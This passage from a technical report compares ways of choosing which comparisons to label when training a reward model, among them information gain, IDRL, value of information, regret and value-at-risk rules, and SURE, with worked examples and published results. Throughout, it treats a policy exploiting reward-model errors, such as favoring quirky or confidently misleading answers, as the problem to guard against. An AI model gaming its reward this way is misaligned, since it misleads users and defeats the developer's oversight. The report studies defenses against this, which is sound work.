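They also tried comparing responses to different prompts, which made learning more efficient in most cases and helped most with the rule that picks the least predictable answers. One likely reason is that such pairs offer a wider range of feature differences. It is uncertain whether human labels would bring the same benefit. A reward model can compare a poem with a tax explanation by subtracting two scores, but a person has to decide how good each is for its own purpose. The policy also never has to choose between answers to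 different prompts, so these labels help only if the reward model learns more from them about features that matter within a prompt.

Active selection carries a further risk when a model supplies the labels. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) shows that a judge's errors can cancel out over an ordinary mix of comparisons but no longer do so when selection changes the mix. For instance, a judge might overrate long answers to factual questions and underrate them for requests for advice. A rule that selects mostly factual questions would then train the reward model to favor long answers.

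### When the winner is already clear

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment*, object that D- and G-optimality depend only on the width of the interval around a reward difference, not on where it lies. If the estimated difference is 2 and the interval runs from 0.5 to 3.5, A is better at every value in the interval. If the estimate is 0.2 and the interval runs from −0.4 to 0.8, the winner is still in doubt. Under G-optimality, the first pair would be labeled because its interval is wider, but Zhao and Jun would label the second. Their approach resembles the adaptive tests that aim at a pass mark, except that the threshold here is a tie between the two rewards.

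Let z be the difference in features between two responses and θ the true weights, so that zᵀθ is the true reward difference. If λ is the share of labels that goes to each pair and H(λ) is the resulting Fisher information, their objective is

min over λ of max over z of √(zᵀ H(λ)⁻¹ z) / |zᵀθ|

The numerator is proportional to the standard error of the difference. G-optimality minimizes this numerator, apart from details of the weighting. The denominator is the distance from a tie. The number of labels needed rises with the square of this ratio, so if two pairs have the same standard error, the pair with a difference of 0.2 needs 100 times as many labels as the pair with a difference of 2.

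Nobody knows θ in advance, so the full algorithm estimates it in rounds and drops pairs as their winners become clear. A simpler greedy version labels the pair with the highest value of

half-width of the interval − |estimated difference|

For the two pairs above, this gives 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Zhao and Jun analyze a case with d independent pairs, in which all but one have a difference of 1 and the last has a small difference ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the G-optimal rule needs d/ε² labels and the greedy rule needs d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, these come to 10,000 and 200 labels.

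The gains on real data are smaller. Zhao and Jun compared their greedy rule with five others on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, using a linear reward model on fixed embeddings. The greedy rule was consistently the most accurate on held-out comparisons over 50 runs. D-optimality did well early but then stalled, which they attribute to its not using the answers already collected. Choosing the pairs predicted to be closest to a tie started slowly but almost caught up. In a test of best-of-8 sampling on 1,000 prompts, two reward models acting as judges favored the responses picked with the greedy rule over those picked with any other rule, at all three labeling budgets. The advantage over D-optimality was small, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

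On synthetic data with 60 clear-cut pairs and 40 close ones, the full algorithm had settled the winner in more pairs than any of the five alternatives, both after about 10,000 labels and after 20,000. Choosing the pairs predicted to be closest to a tie did much worse than the other methods because the close pairs all shared one direction in feature space, so this rule collected too little data on the other directions.

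The objective has two drawbacks for limiting overoptimization. In the example with 100 pairs, about half of the 200 labels go to one pair whose responses differ by only 0.1 points, so picking the wrong response would do almost no harm. Such pairs matter for Zhao and Jun's goal, a reward model that ranks all responses correctly, but an optimizer that mostly exploits large errors gains little from them. The rule also stops selecting a pair once its interval excludes zero, so it misses any exploit where the reward model is confidently wrong.

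### The case for information gain

The developer can calculate information gain from posterior samples and predicted answers, without forecasting what the policy will do or training a policy for each possible reward. Houlsby and colleagues argue more generally that information-based methods are useful when the eventual task is unknown, when a model has to serve several tasks, or when calculating the effect on a decision would take too much computation. Stanford's *Action*, a textbook chapter on preference learning, distinguishes measurement, whose goal is to reduce uncertainty, from reward maximization, whose goal is to act well despite it.

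A developer who uses labeling to measure human preferences can reuse the reward model if training later starts from a different policy, uses a weaker KL penalty or includes new prompts. Labels chosen for their effect on one policy might cover the wrong mistakes after such a change.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) provides early evidence for this. Users choose between reward functions, judging each by the behavior it would produce. In one example, Alice is designing a flight-booking agent and penalizes price and stops. The agent picks the right flight in training, so she doesn't notice that she forgot to penalize overnight flights. It later books an overnight flight when the options are different. The proposed method would have asked her to choose between a reward function that picks a $6 overnight flight and one that picks an $8 daytime flight. Neither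 flight is the best available, but her answer would show how much she dislikes flying at night.

The method selects questions by expected information gain. To keep the search manageable, it builds each set of options by adding one option at a time, which worked as well as searching 10,000 random sets. Mindermann and colleagues asked 20 questions in each experiment, then measured regret in environments the questions had not covered. Regret was much lower than with random questions, and the advantage grew as learning went on, probably because random questions rarely addressed the little uncertainty that remained. The conditions were favorable, since the researchers could compute the posterior exactly over a million candidate reward functions and the simulated users answered according to the same formula that the method used to interpret their answers.

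### The objection

Expected information gain does not account for how useful the information is. Suppose the posterior gives equal probability to one poor response being 2 points better than another and to it being 2 points worse. Comparing them gives 0.47 bits. The comparison with the quirky response gave 0.14 bits, so the rule would select the comparison between the two poor responses first. No well-optimized policy would produce either of them under any plausible reward function, while the optimizer is about to select the quirky response.

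*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) develops this objection. Many reward functions lead to the same behavior, and labels that distinguish between them are wasted if only behavior matters. Information gain also treats a weight that affects a handful of trajectories as no less important than one that affects nearly all of them. And it ignores where the reward function will be used, so it may choose comparisons poorly when people judge simulated behavior and the reward is then used to train a real robot. The same objection applies to most optimal designs because, as *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* points out, their objectives are mainly about learning preferences or reward models.

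Their alternative lets the developer define when two reward functions agree, for example when they rank a given set of trajectories the same way. It then selects the question whose answer should bring two functions drawn at random from the posterior into the closest agreement. Information gain is a special case of this rule. In tests on a synthetic task, a simulated assistive robot and language data, the alternative did up to 85% better than information gain at learning rewards that transferred to new settings.

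To target overoptimization, the developer would have to forecast which responses the optimizer is likely to favor and choose a set of them. Scoring by information gain otherwise avoids this forecast, and if it were wrong, the developer would collect labels for the wrong responses.

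## Scoring a comparison by its effect on the policy

A developer who is willing to forecast the optimizer's behavior can score a comparison by how its answer would change the policy. These rules start with a sample of plausible reward functions and the behavior each would lead to. The least cautious rules score a comparison only by how well it distinguishes between policies that might be best. Others take into account how much reward a wrong choice would lose, and the most cautious use only the largest possible loss.

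### Information about differences between policies

Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, also use information gain, but to learn which policy is best rather than to learn every reward equally well. In their example, a robot collects food for a person whose tastes it has yet to learn. A small grid contains a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn, and the robot can take only four steps. Two routes might be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the choice between them depends only on the apple and the corn. A method that tries to learn every reward equally well asks about all four foods, while their method, IDRL, needs only two questions.

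It works with the value of a policy, G(π), which is the reward in each situation multiplied by how often the policy gets there, added up over all situations. For a language model, this is the average reward of its responses. IDRL draws several reward functions from the posterior and trains a candidate policy for each. It then finds the two candidates whose difference in value is most uncertain:

π₁, π₂ = argmax H(G(π) − G(π′))

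Finally, it picks the question q whose answer gives the most information about that difference:

q = argmax I(G(π₁) − G(π₂); answer to q)

Here H is entropy and I is expected information gain. With a Gaussian posterior, both formulas reduce to variances. The method picks the two policies whose difference has the largest variance, then picks the question that is expected to leave the smallest variance.

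Lindner and colleagues rejected the more obvious target, information about which policy is best, because it requires a probability for every possible policy and would use labels to separate policies that are almost equally good.

They tested IDRL on simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A program rated clips of behavior. After 20 ratings, the average regret was as follows:

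| Rule | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, candidate policies trained once | 7.6 | 12 |
| IDRL, candidates updated for every question | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Random choice and information gain about the reward both spread the questions over the whole corridor. IDRL first selected clips near the starting position, then clips further along as the policy learned to move. Its reward model was more accurate where it affected the policy, though not necessarily overall.

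The improvement required much more computation. The full version ran for about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the other rules. Training the candidates only once cut the time to 20 hours for the Swimmer and 10 for the Ant, but lost much of the improvement.

Results were less consistent with neural reward models and comparisons. Across eight standard robot tasks, with 1,400 simulated comparisons each, IDRL learned good policies faster on average than random choice or information gain. It was clearly better on Hopper, about equal on Walker2d and worse than random choice on HalfCheetah, with five runs per task. It also took about 80 hours instead of 20, because it trained three extra policies. Some of the variation probably came from the pool of possible questions, which normally included clips from the candidate policies. On the Swimmer task, IDRL did better without those clips.

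Dependence on the candidates is a particular problem for overoptimization. If all candidates do something equally often, its reward cancels out of the difference in value, as the cherry's did. Suppose that, in the invented example, every sampled reward function scores the quirky response higher than the best ordinary one. Every candidate policy will then produce the quirky response, so IDRL's criterion will give no reason to query it, even if its reward varies widely across the samples. Adding the starting policy to the candidates would help, because that policy rarely produces the quirk and so its difference in value from the others depends on the quirk's reward.

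IDRL may also produce reward models that transfer poorly. In a grid with different walls, the best route might depend on the cherry and the pear, which the robot learned nothing about. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that a method designed for one environment may not be the best for learning a reward for others, and suggest choosing questions for a range of environments instead.

### Reward functions that lead to the same behavior

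Ellis and colleagues let the developer specify that range. If f(r, r′) measures how well two reward functions agree on whatever matters in deployment, the score of a comparison is

Σ_y E[P(y | r) P(y | r′) f(r, r′)] / E[P(y | r)]

where y runs over the two possible answers, and r and r′ are independent draws from the current posterior. This equals the average agreement between two draws after the answer arrives, yet it requires samples only from the posterior before the answer. A developer can therefore score thousands of comparisons with one set of samples.

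Suppose four reward functions are equally probable. Functions 1 and 2 lead the policy to response A, and functions 3 and 4 lead it to response B. One comparison separates 1 and 3 from 2 and 4, while another separates 1 and 2 from 3 and 4. If answers are 88% reliable, each comparison gives 0.47 bits of information about the reward function. Two draws from the posterior lead to different responses half the time after the first comparison, but only 21% of the time after the second. If f counts reward functions as equal when they lead to the same response, the rule chooses the second comparison, whereas information gain ranks the two equally.

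One of the versions that Ellis and colleagues tested converts the rewards of N chosen responses into shares,

share of response i = e^(r(x_i)) / Σ_j e^(r(x_j))

and measures disagreement as the distance between the two lists of shares. This is convenient for language models. If the N responses come from the starting policy and the rewards are first divided by the penalty strength τ, the shares approximate how often a fully optimized policy would give each response. A developer could thus compare the policies that two reward functions lead to without training either one. The approximation fails for exploits too rare to appear in the list, however, so the adversarial searches described earlier would have to supply them.

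The experiments in which this rule beat information gain focused on transfer. In the first, the reward depended on 15 features, 10 of which were distributed differently in deployment. In the second, simulated users judged where one model of robot arm should hold a spoon to feed a patient, and the learned reward had to work for a different arm. The third used comparisons of comments from a Reddit forum for veterinary questions to learn a reward for comments on philosophy. In the first experiment, each version of the rule did best on its own measure of agreement, but in the third, one version did best on both measures.

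These results show better agreement with the true rewards, but Ellis and colleagues did not train policies on the learned rewards. Simulated users gave all the answers, about 95% of them correct. The reward functions had few parameters, and extending the method to deep networks remains future work. The simple f in the example treats trivial and disastrous differences in behavior alike, so a developer who wants to weigh the size of mistakes has to build that into f.

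### The value of an answer

Decision theory supplies a measure with stakes built in. The value of information is the expected improvement in the chosen policy's true reward from hearing an answer first. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019), a paper on recommender systems, gives the usual definition. In the notation used here, it is

VOI(q) = Σ_y P(y) max_π E[G(π) | y] − max_π E[G(π)]

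The first term is the expected reward if the developer chooses the policy after seeing the answer, and the second is the expected reward of the best policy they could choose now.

The quirky response shows how this works. Suppose again that it is worth 4 with a probability of 95% and −1 with a probability of 5%, that a typical response is worth 0, and that the best ordinary response is worth 3. With no further answers, the best choice is the quirky response, which has an expected reward of 3.75. Now a labeler compares it with the typical response:

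| Answer | Probability | Expected reward of the quirky response | Best choice | Expected reward of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quirky response is better | 94.6% | 3.93 | Quirky | 3.93 |
| Typical response is better | 5.4% | 0.59 | Best ordinary | 3.00 |

The average of the last column is 3.88, so the answer is worth 0.13 points. Comparing the two poor responses from the end of the last section is worth nothing, because no answer would lead the developer to choose either of them.

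The developer can express the value of information in the same units as reward and stop collecting comparisons when that value falls below the cost of a label. But calculating it requires finding the best policy for each possible answer to each candidate comparison. This is feasible for best-of-n sampling, where a new posterior only re-ranks existing responses. Reinforcement learning would require two training runs per candidate, one for each answer.

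Looking only one answer ahead can also be misleading. Suppose the labeler compares the quirky response directly with the best ordinary one. People would often prefer the ordinary response even if the quirky one were worth 4, so one such answer would lower the quirky response's expected reward only to 3.19. That is still above 3, so the choice would not change and the value of information is exactly zero. Two answers in favor of the ordinary response would lower it to 1.94 and change the choice, which makes a pair of these comparisons worth 0.12 points. A rule that scores questions one at a time will miss two questions that matter only in combination, a problem that *Active Collaborative Filtering* (2012) warns of.

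An overconfident posterior has the same effect. If the posterior probability that the quirky response is bad were 0.1% instead of 5%, an answer in favor of the typical response would leave the quirky one's expected reward at 3.8. The value of information would again be zero, although a few repeated answers could expose the error.

Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, found a shortcut for questions in which people choose from a set. If answers contain no noise, the set with the highest value of information is also the set from which a person's own pick would be best on average. For a comparison, this means finding the two responses that maximize

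E[max(r(A), r(B))]

The proof has two steps. First, after a person picks A, the developer can choose A or something better, so asking is worth at least as much as letting the person keep the pick. Second, replacing each option in the best question with whatever the developer would choose after that answer gives a set that is at least as good to pick from as the question was to ask. So the best question to ask and the best set to pick from have equal value.

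Finding the best set of options to choose from is much easier because it doesn't require updating the posterior for each answer. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) reports that a simple search that adds one option at a time reaches at least 63% of the best possible value. The paper uses this method to help people find changes that would reverse an automated decision, such as a refused loan.

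Noise weakens the result because people sometimes pick the worse response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this lowers the expected reward of the pick by at most 0.28 points, which is negligible if responses differ by tens of points. In the quirky example, however, knowing the truth for certain would add only 0.20 points, so the guarantee doesn't ensure any gain. The shortcut would recommend comparing the quirky response directly with the best ordinary one, but a single noisy answer to that question has no value.

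### Regret between plausible rewards

The value of information averages over everything the posterior considers possible. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, instead look for a pair of reward functions for which confusing one with the other would be costly. If π₁ is the best policy for r₁ and π₂ the best for r₂, the score in terms of reward differences is

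P(r₁) P(r₂) [r₁(π₁) − r₁(π₂) + r₂(π₂) − r₂(π₁)]

The bracket adds the regret from following r₂ when r₁ is true to the regret from following r₁ when r₂ is true. Wilde and colleagues measured both regrets as ratios of costs. The rule selects the pair with the highest score, and a person then compares the two policies' behavior.

In the quirky example, the regrets are 1 and 4 points, so the score is 0.95 × 0.05 × 5 = 0.24. The rule would select the direct comparison, even though a one-answer lookahead gives it no value, and could select it again. This makes the rule less likely to stop too early.

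Wilde and colleagues compared their maximum-regret rule with the information-gain method of Bıyık and colleagues in three simulations, asking 10 questions in each run. In a driving task with four features, the two methods did about equally well. With more features, the maximum-regret rule had nearly eliminated the error by the eighth question in three-quarters of the runs. Information gain made little progress after the sixth question, and its error was still as high as 20% in some runs. In the third task, a robot had to learn which of 18 areas to avoid. Maximum regret found the best path in nearly every run after five questions, while the average error with information gain was still about 15% after eight.

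The questions were also easier to answer because the two behaviors differ a lot in value. Simulated users gave the right answer 94% of the time in the first driving task, compared with 84% under information gain. The rates were 96% and 92% in the harder driving task, and 99% for both rules in the navigation task. Wilde and colleagues tested only simulated users and leave a study with real people to future work.

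The rule requires computing the best behavior for every reward function it considers, which Ellis and colleagues regard as its main practical drawback. Wilde and colleagues handled this by computing behavior for 200 sampled reward functions in advance. That is practical for paths on a road, but doing the same for language models would require training 200 of them, which is impractical.

Multiplying by the probabilities doesn't fully protect the rule from implausible rewards. Suppose three reward functions have probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%. Confusing the first two would lead to a total loss of 2 points, for a score of 0.5 × 0.49 × 2 = 0.49. Confusing the first and third would lead to a loss of 200 points, for a score of 0.5 × 0.01 × 200 = 1. The rule would therefore prioritize distinguishing the first from the third, even though the third has a probability of only 1%. This is sensible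 if a loss of 200 points is really possible, but samples from a poorly fitted posterior may include extreme values that nobody believes.

Wilde and colleagues also tested whether reward estimates that work well in one situation work well in new ones. For thousands of imperfect estimates in the first driving task, they measured the error in the weights, the loss from the resulting behavior, and the loss in new traffic situations. The loss in new situations had a correlation of 0.92 with the loss in the original situation and 0.28 with the error in the weights. With more features, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27. In the navigation task, neither measure predicted performance on new routes, because little can be inferred about how a person feels about one area from how they feel about another. Learning to avoid mistakes in one situation therefore seems to help in others only when the same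 features matter in both. For a language model, labels that correct an excessive preference for length may help on all kinds of prompts, while labels about one medical topic may not help on another.

### Planning for the worst case

Minimax regret leaves out probabilities altogether. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, assume only that the true reward lies in a known set, for example between an upper and a lower limit for each action in each situation. They define the criterion in three stages:

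R(π, r) = max_π′ [r(π′) − r(π)]

MR(π) = max_r R(π, r)

MMR = min_π MR(π)

R is the regret of a policy if the reward function is r. MR is the policy's highest regret under any reward function in the set, and MMR is the lowest MR that any policy can achieve. If the developer chooses a policy that achieves MMR, its regret will be no higher than MMR under any reward function in the set.

In the quirky example, choosing the quirky response could lose 4 points and choosing the best ordinary one could lose 1. If the developer has to choose one, the criterion selects the ordinary response, even though the quirky one has a 95% chance of being better. This makes the criterion a useful defense against exploits, but its choice depends entirely on the limits. If the developer raised the quirky response's upper limit from 4 to 40 to be safe, choosing the ordinary response could lose 37 points, and the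 criterion would select the quirky one.

The criterion also suggests what to ask next. Besides the minimax policy, the calculation produces the reward function that hurts it most and the best policy for that function. Regan and Boutilier give each action a in each situation s the score

max[f(s, a), g(s, a)] × Δ(s, a)

where f and g are how often the two policies take the action, and Δ is the distance between the limits on its reward. They ask about the action with the highest score, in the form "Is the reward at least b?", with b halfway between the limits. Each answer cuts the remaining range in half.

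On random problems with 50 unknown rewards, this procedure reduced worst-case regret to zero with fewer than 100 questions on average. Finding a nearly optimal policy took fewer than 50, and the rest proved that it was good. The total width of the ranges was still 67.8% of its initial value. A rule that always halved the widest range reduced the total to 15.6% but lowered regret more slowly. In a larger problem, which involved assigning computing resources to two servers, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered 12% of the 900 unknown rewards.

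Exact calculation was feasible only for small problems, though an approximation took less than 3 seconds on the larger one. The procedure also assumes correct answers. One mistake can exclude the true reward from the set, and the guarantee then no longer holds. Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to later work. Assuming correct answers is a serious limitation with human comparisons, because labelers may disagree a quarter of the time.

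Their questions set limits on single rewards, but the same idea works for comparisons. The developer asks a person to compare the minimax choice with the best choice under the most damaging reward function. *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (2020), a longer paper by Viappiani and Boutilier, describes this method as effective in practice but without strong guarantees about how much regret one answer will remove. The paper also extends their shortcut to minimax regret and gives a search that starts from this pair and finds a pair that is provably at least as good.

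### Value-at-risk

A developer can keep much of this caution without planning for rewards that are almost certainly false. Value-at-risk is a loss that is exceeded only with a stated small probability. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use it to decide where a robot should ask for help. Their robot learns a reward from demonstrations. For each situation s and each reward function r drawn from the posterior, they calculate

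loss(s, r) = V*_r(s) − V^π_r(s)

V* is the value of the best policy for r, starting from s. V^π is the value of the robot's current policy, which is the best one for the most probable reward function. The robot sorts the losses for each situation, estimates their 95th percentile, and asks about the situation where that percentile is highest.

Measuring loss against the best available policy avoids questions that can't improve the policy. In one small grid, the robot could not avoid crossing one type of square from several starting positions. A rule based on uncertainty about the best action kept asking about those positions. The value-at-risk rule, which measures loss against the best available policy, asked about a different type of square that the robot could avoid.

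In some experiments in this work, a person demonstrates the right action instead of comparing two options. In others, the robot performs a sequence of actions and the person marks the good and bad parts. Brown and colleagues did not test the idea on a language model, but a developer could adapt it by finding the prompts with the highest value-at-risk, then pairing the policy's response with the response that scores highest under one of the reward functions that produce the high loss.

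With demonstrations, the rule reduced loss faster than random choice and the uncertainty rule. With marked sequences, it learned less per question than a method based on information gain, but it chose a question in 0.01 seconds, while that method took 866 seconds. The rule only slightly outperformed random choice in the standard grids, where almost any question was informative. In grids with few informative starting points, random choice needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations as the rule to bring the worst loss close to zero. In a simulated table-setting task, asking about the riskiest of 50 random table layouts led to smaller placement errors than asking about random ones, and the estimated limit stayed above the actual worst error.

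Value-at-risk changes abruptly when the chance of a loss crosses the chosen cutoff, which is 5% for a 95% value-at-risk. If the quirky response has a 6% chance of being bad, choosing it has a 95% value-at-risk of 4 points. If the chance is 4%, the value-at-risk is zero, even if the possible loss is 400 points.

Estimating the tail also takes many samples. The largest of n independent samples exceeds the 95th percentile with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which first reaches 95% at n = 59. With fewer samples, even the largest observed loss is not a reliable upper limit on the value-at-risk. A five-member ensemble is far too small, but a last-layer Laplace approximation can supply thousands of samples with little compute. More samples do not help if the posterior is wrong, because a bad outcome that none of the reward functions predicts adds nothing to the estimated loss. All the other rules described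 so far have the same limitation.

### Uncertainty where good policies go

In most of these methods, training a policy for every sampled reward function takes the most computation. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026) uses only the current policy. Its method, SURE, chooses which situations in a fixed set of recorded behavior to label with a reward.

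It trains against a pessimistic reward, which is the estimated reward minus a penalty for uncertainty. Let J be the true value of a policy and J̃ its value under the pessimistic reward. The loss from using the learned policy π instead of the best policy π* is then

J(π*) − J(π) = [J(π*) − J̃(π*)] + [J̃(π*) − J̃(π)] + [J̃(π) − J(π)]

The first bracket is the amount by which the pessimistic reward underrates the best policy. The second is the training algorithm's failure to find the best policy for the reward it was given. The last is the amount by which the reward overrates the learned policy, which is what grows during overoptimization. If the penalty is large enough, the pessimistic reward never exceeds the true one, so the last bracket is at most zero. Zhang and colleagues arrive at the bound

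loss ≤ Γ + (2α / (1 − γ)) √(E_π*[σ²])

Γ depends only on the recorded behavior, so labels cannot change it. Here γ is the discount factor, α sets the size of the penalty, and σ is the uncertainty of the reward. The average is over the situations that the best policy would visit.

The bound from Hu and colleagues, given earlier in the report, depends on errors on the behavior the current policy produces, while this one depends on uncertainty about the behavior the best policy would produce. The difference comes from the pessimistic reward. A developer who trains against the plain score has no guarantee about the last bracket, so also needs labels on the behavior the optimizer is moving toward.

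Nobody knows in advance where the best policy goes, so SURE uses a substitute. It takes the recorded situations that the current policy's value estimates rank highest and calculates how likely each unlabeled situation is to lead to them. It mixes this with the distribution of the recorded behavior, in case the estimates are wrong. If ρ is the result, the score is

ρ × σ² / (1 + σ²)

For example, a situation with a ρ of 0.1 and a σ of 0.5 scores 0.02, while one with a ρ of 0.01 and a σ of 1 scores 0.005. The second situation is more uncertain, but it scores lower because it is less likely to lead to a good outcome.

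Zhang and colleagues measured what share of the situations needed labels before the policy reached 95% of the performance it would have with all of them labeled, averaging over 50 trials:

| Task | SURE | Adapted IDRL | Uncertainty alone | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 0.20% | 0.32% | 1.96% | 2.25% |
| Large maze | 0.15% | 0.64% | 2.79% | 2.88% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.71% | 6.18% | 2.49% | 7.06% |

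IDRL did well in the mazes, where it is easy to estimate how much two policies differ in value, but not with the more complex HalfCheetah robot. To reach 80% of full performance there, IDRL needed 2.20% of the labels, while random choice needed 0.36% and SURE needed only slightly less, 0.30%. Lindner and colleagues had also found that a different version of IDRL did worse than random choice on HalfCheetah.

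The theory assumes that rewards and movements are linear in known features. In the larger simulated problem built to satisfy this assumption, SURE needed 12 labels to reach 95% of full performance, the same number as a rule that computed the reduction in the bound directly, while random choice needed 132. SURE's advantage on the other tasks is encouraging because it had to learn the features there. The advantage also persisted when Zhang and colleagues replaced the training algorithm with two others.

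SURE selects single situations and receives a number for each, so these results don't show that it would work for comparisons. This difference matters when the reward model is confident but wrong. With numerical labels, σ depends only on which features have labels, so an unfamiliar response remains uncertain until someone rates it, even if its predicted reward is as high as 4. In a Bradley-Terry comparison, the information also contains the factor p(1 − p), which is small when the reward model is confident about the winner. A developer who adapted SURE to comparisons would therefore have to pair an overrated response with one of similar predicted reward. Otherwise, the selection score could again rank the most important comparisons near the bottom.

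## Information gain and risk compared on one example

Information gain and the value of information can rank the same two questions in opposite orders. An invented example, small enough to work out by hand, shows why. It also shows some cases that both rules miss.

Suppose a developer can pay for one more label and labelers answer correctly 90% of the time. Question A is which of two writing styles people prefer. Each style has a 50% chance of being the preferred one, and using the right one is worth 0.5 points. Question B is whether people are better served by confident answers, which the optimizer has begun to favor, or plain ones. There is a 90% chance that confident answers are worth 1 point each and a 10% chance that they mislead people and are worth −5 each. A plain answer is worth 0. Both choices come up on every prompt.

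### Scoring both questions

Information gain is the entropy of the predicted answer minus the entropy that label noise would leave if we knew the truth. With labelers who are right 90% of the time, the noise is 0.47 bits for either question. For A, the labeler is equally likely to pick either style, so the answer has an entropy of 1 bit and the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. For B, the chance that the labeler picks the confident answer is

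0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

An answer with this probability has an entropy of 0.68 bits, so the gain is 0.68 − 0.47 = 0.21 bits. A developer who ranks questions by information gain will ask A.

The value of information favors B. Without a label, either style has an expected value of 0.25. With one, the style that the labeler picks is right 90% of the time and has an expected value of 0.45, so the label on A is worth 0.20 points. For B, the expected reward of a confident answer without a label is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.40. That is better than 0, so the developer would let the policy give confident answers. A label could change this:

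| Labeler prefers | Probability | Chance that confident answers are good | Their expected reward | Best choice | Expected reward of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answer | 82% | 98.8% | 0.93 | Confident | 0.93 |
| Plain answer | 18% | 50% | −2 | Plain | 0 |

The average of the last column is 0.82 × 0.93 = 0.76, so the label on B is worth 0.76 − 0.40 = 0.36 points.

B is also the better choice by value-at-risk. Before any label, the developer chooses confident answers and has a 10% chance of a regret of 5, so the 95% value-at-risk is 5. With a label on B, there is a 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% chance that the labeler wrongly approves bad confident answers, for a regret of 5, and a 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% chance that the labeler wrongly rejects good ones, for a regret of 1. Regret is zero in the other 90% of cases, so the 95% value-at-risk falls to 1. A label on A leaves it at 5.

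Two other rules from the earlier sections split the same way:

| Score | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain (bits) | **0.53** | 0.21 |
| Variance of the predicted choice | **0.16** | 0.06 |
| Value of information (points) | 0.20 | **0.36** |
| Maximum-regret score | 0.25 | **0.54** |
| 95% value-at-risk for confident answers after the label | 5 | **1** |

The first two scores depend only on probabilities. If bad confident answers had a reward of −0.5 instead of −5, B would still give 0.21 bits, but the label would have no value. Even after an unfavorable label, confident answers would have an expected reward of 0.25, so the developer would keep using them.

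The next question depends on the answer to B. If the labeler prefers the confident answer, a second label on B has no value, because even an unfavorable one would only bring the probability of the bad case back to 10%. If the labeler prefers the plain answer, the two possibilities are equally likely, and a second label is worth 0.20 points and 0.53 bits, which are coincidentally the same scores as question A's.

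### Changing the assumptions

If confident answers come up on only one prompt in ten, the label on B is worth 0.036 points per prompt, and A is the better question. B is worth more than A only if confident answers come up on at least 56% of prompts. The relevant frequency is the one after optimization, which may be much higher than the current one if the optimizer favors confident answers. The information gain from B is 0.21 bits at any frequency.

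The result also depends on the assumption that labelers are equally accurate on both questions. Under the Bradley-Terry model, where accuracy rises with the difference in reward, labelers would pick the better style only 62% of the time, but would recognize good confident answers 73% of the time and bad ones 99% of the time. The information gain is then 0.04 bits for A and 0.16 for B, and the value of information is 0.06 and 0.25 points, so both rules choose B. Information gain does better at finding serious failures when labelers can see them easily. A confident falsehood may be hard to see, and then a fixed accuracy of 90% is closer to the truth, or even too high.

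Now go back to the original example, but reduce the probability of the bad case from 10% to 1%. The expected reward of confident answers is 0.94. The labeler prefers the plain answer with probability

0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.108

and the bad case then has a probability of 0.009 / 0.108, or 8.3%. Confident answers still have an expected reward of 0.5, so the developer would keep them whatever the labeler says. One label on B is worth exactly zero, although it carries 0.025 bits. The 95% value-at-risk is also zero, because the bad case is rarer than the 5% cutoff.

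Two labels together do have value. Assuming the two labelers make their mistakes independently, both favor the plain answer with probability 0.018, and the bad case then has a probability of 45%. Confident answers would then have an expected reward of −1.70, so switching to plain ones gains 1.70 points. The pair is worth 0.018 × 1.70 = 0.031 points.

More generally, k labels can change the choice only if the bad case has a probability above

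1 / (1 + 5 × 9ᵏ)

The 9 is the ratio of right to wrong answers, and the 5 is the ratio of the loss to the gain. Labels are worthless when the probability of the bad case is below a threshold, which is 2.2% for one label, 0.25% for two and 0.03% for three. If labelers are right 75% of the time, which is closer to the agreement rates that Stiennon and colleagues measured, the ratio of right to wrong answers is 3 and the threshold for one label is 6.3%. Larger losses lower the threshold. If the bad case were worth −20, one label would be worth 0.08 points even at a probability of 1%.

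Question A has the same problem after its first label. One more answer can at most return the odds to 50–50, so it is worth nothing, but two more together are worth 0.036 points. A developer who looked only one label ahead would therefore stop after one label on A, even though another pair of labels on either question would still be useful.

Finally, suppose the posterior gives the bad case a probability of zero. The information gain, the value of information, the maximum-regret score and the value-at-risk are then all zero, even if confident answers are in fact worth −5. Labels collected for some other reason could still reveal the error. If the posterior were right, three labelers in a row would prefer the plain answer only once in a thousand times, so three such labels would be good reason to distrust the reward model. Updating this posterior would not reveal the error, because a probability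 of zero stays zero whatever the labelers say. The developer has to compare the labels with the predictions and, if they clash, change the model.

### Tests on language models

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) compared a rule for selecting informative responses with a rule for finding the best response. The language model Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and a selection rule picked two. A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro simulated the labeler's choice between them. Ten small networks, trained as an ensemble on top of a frozen language model, learned from these choices in batches of 32.

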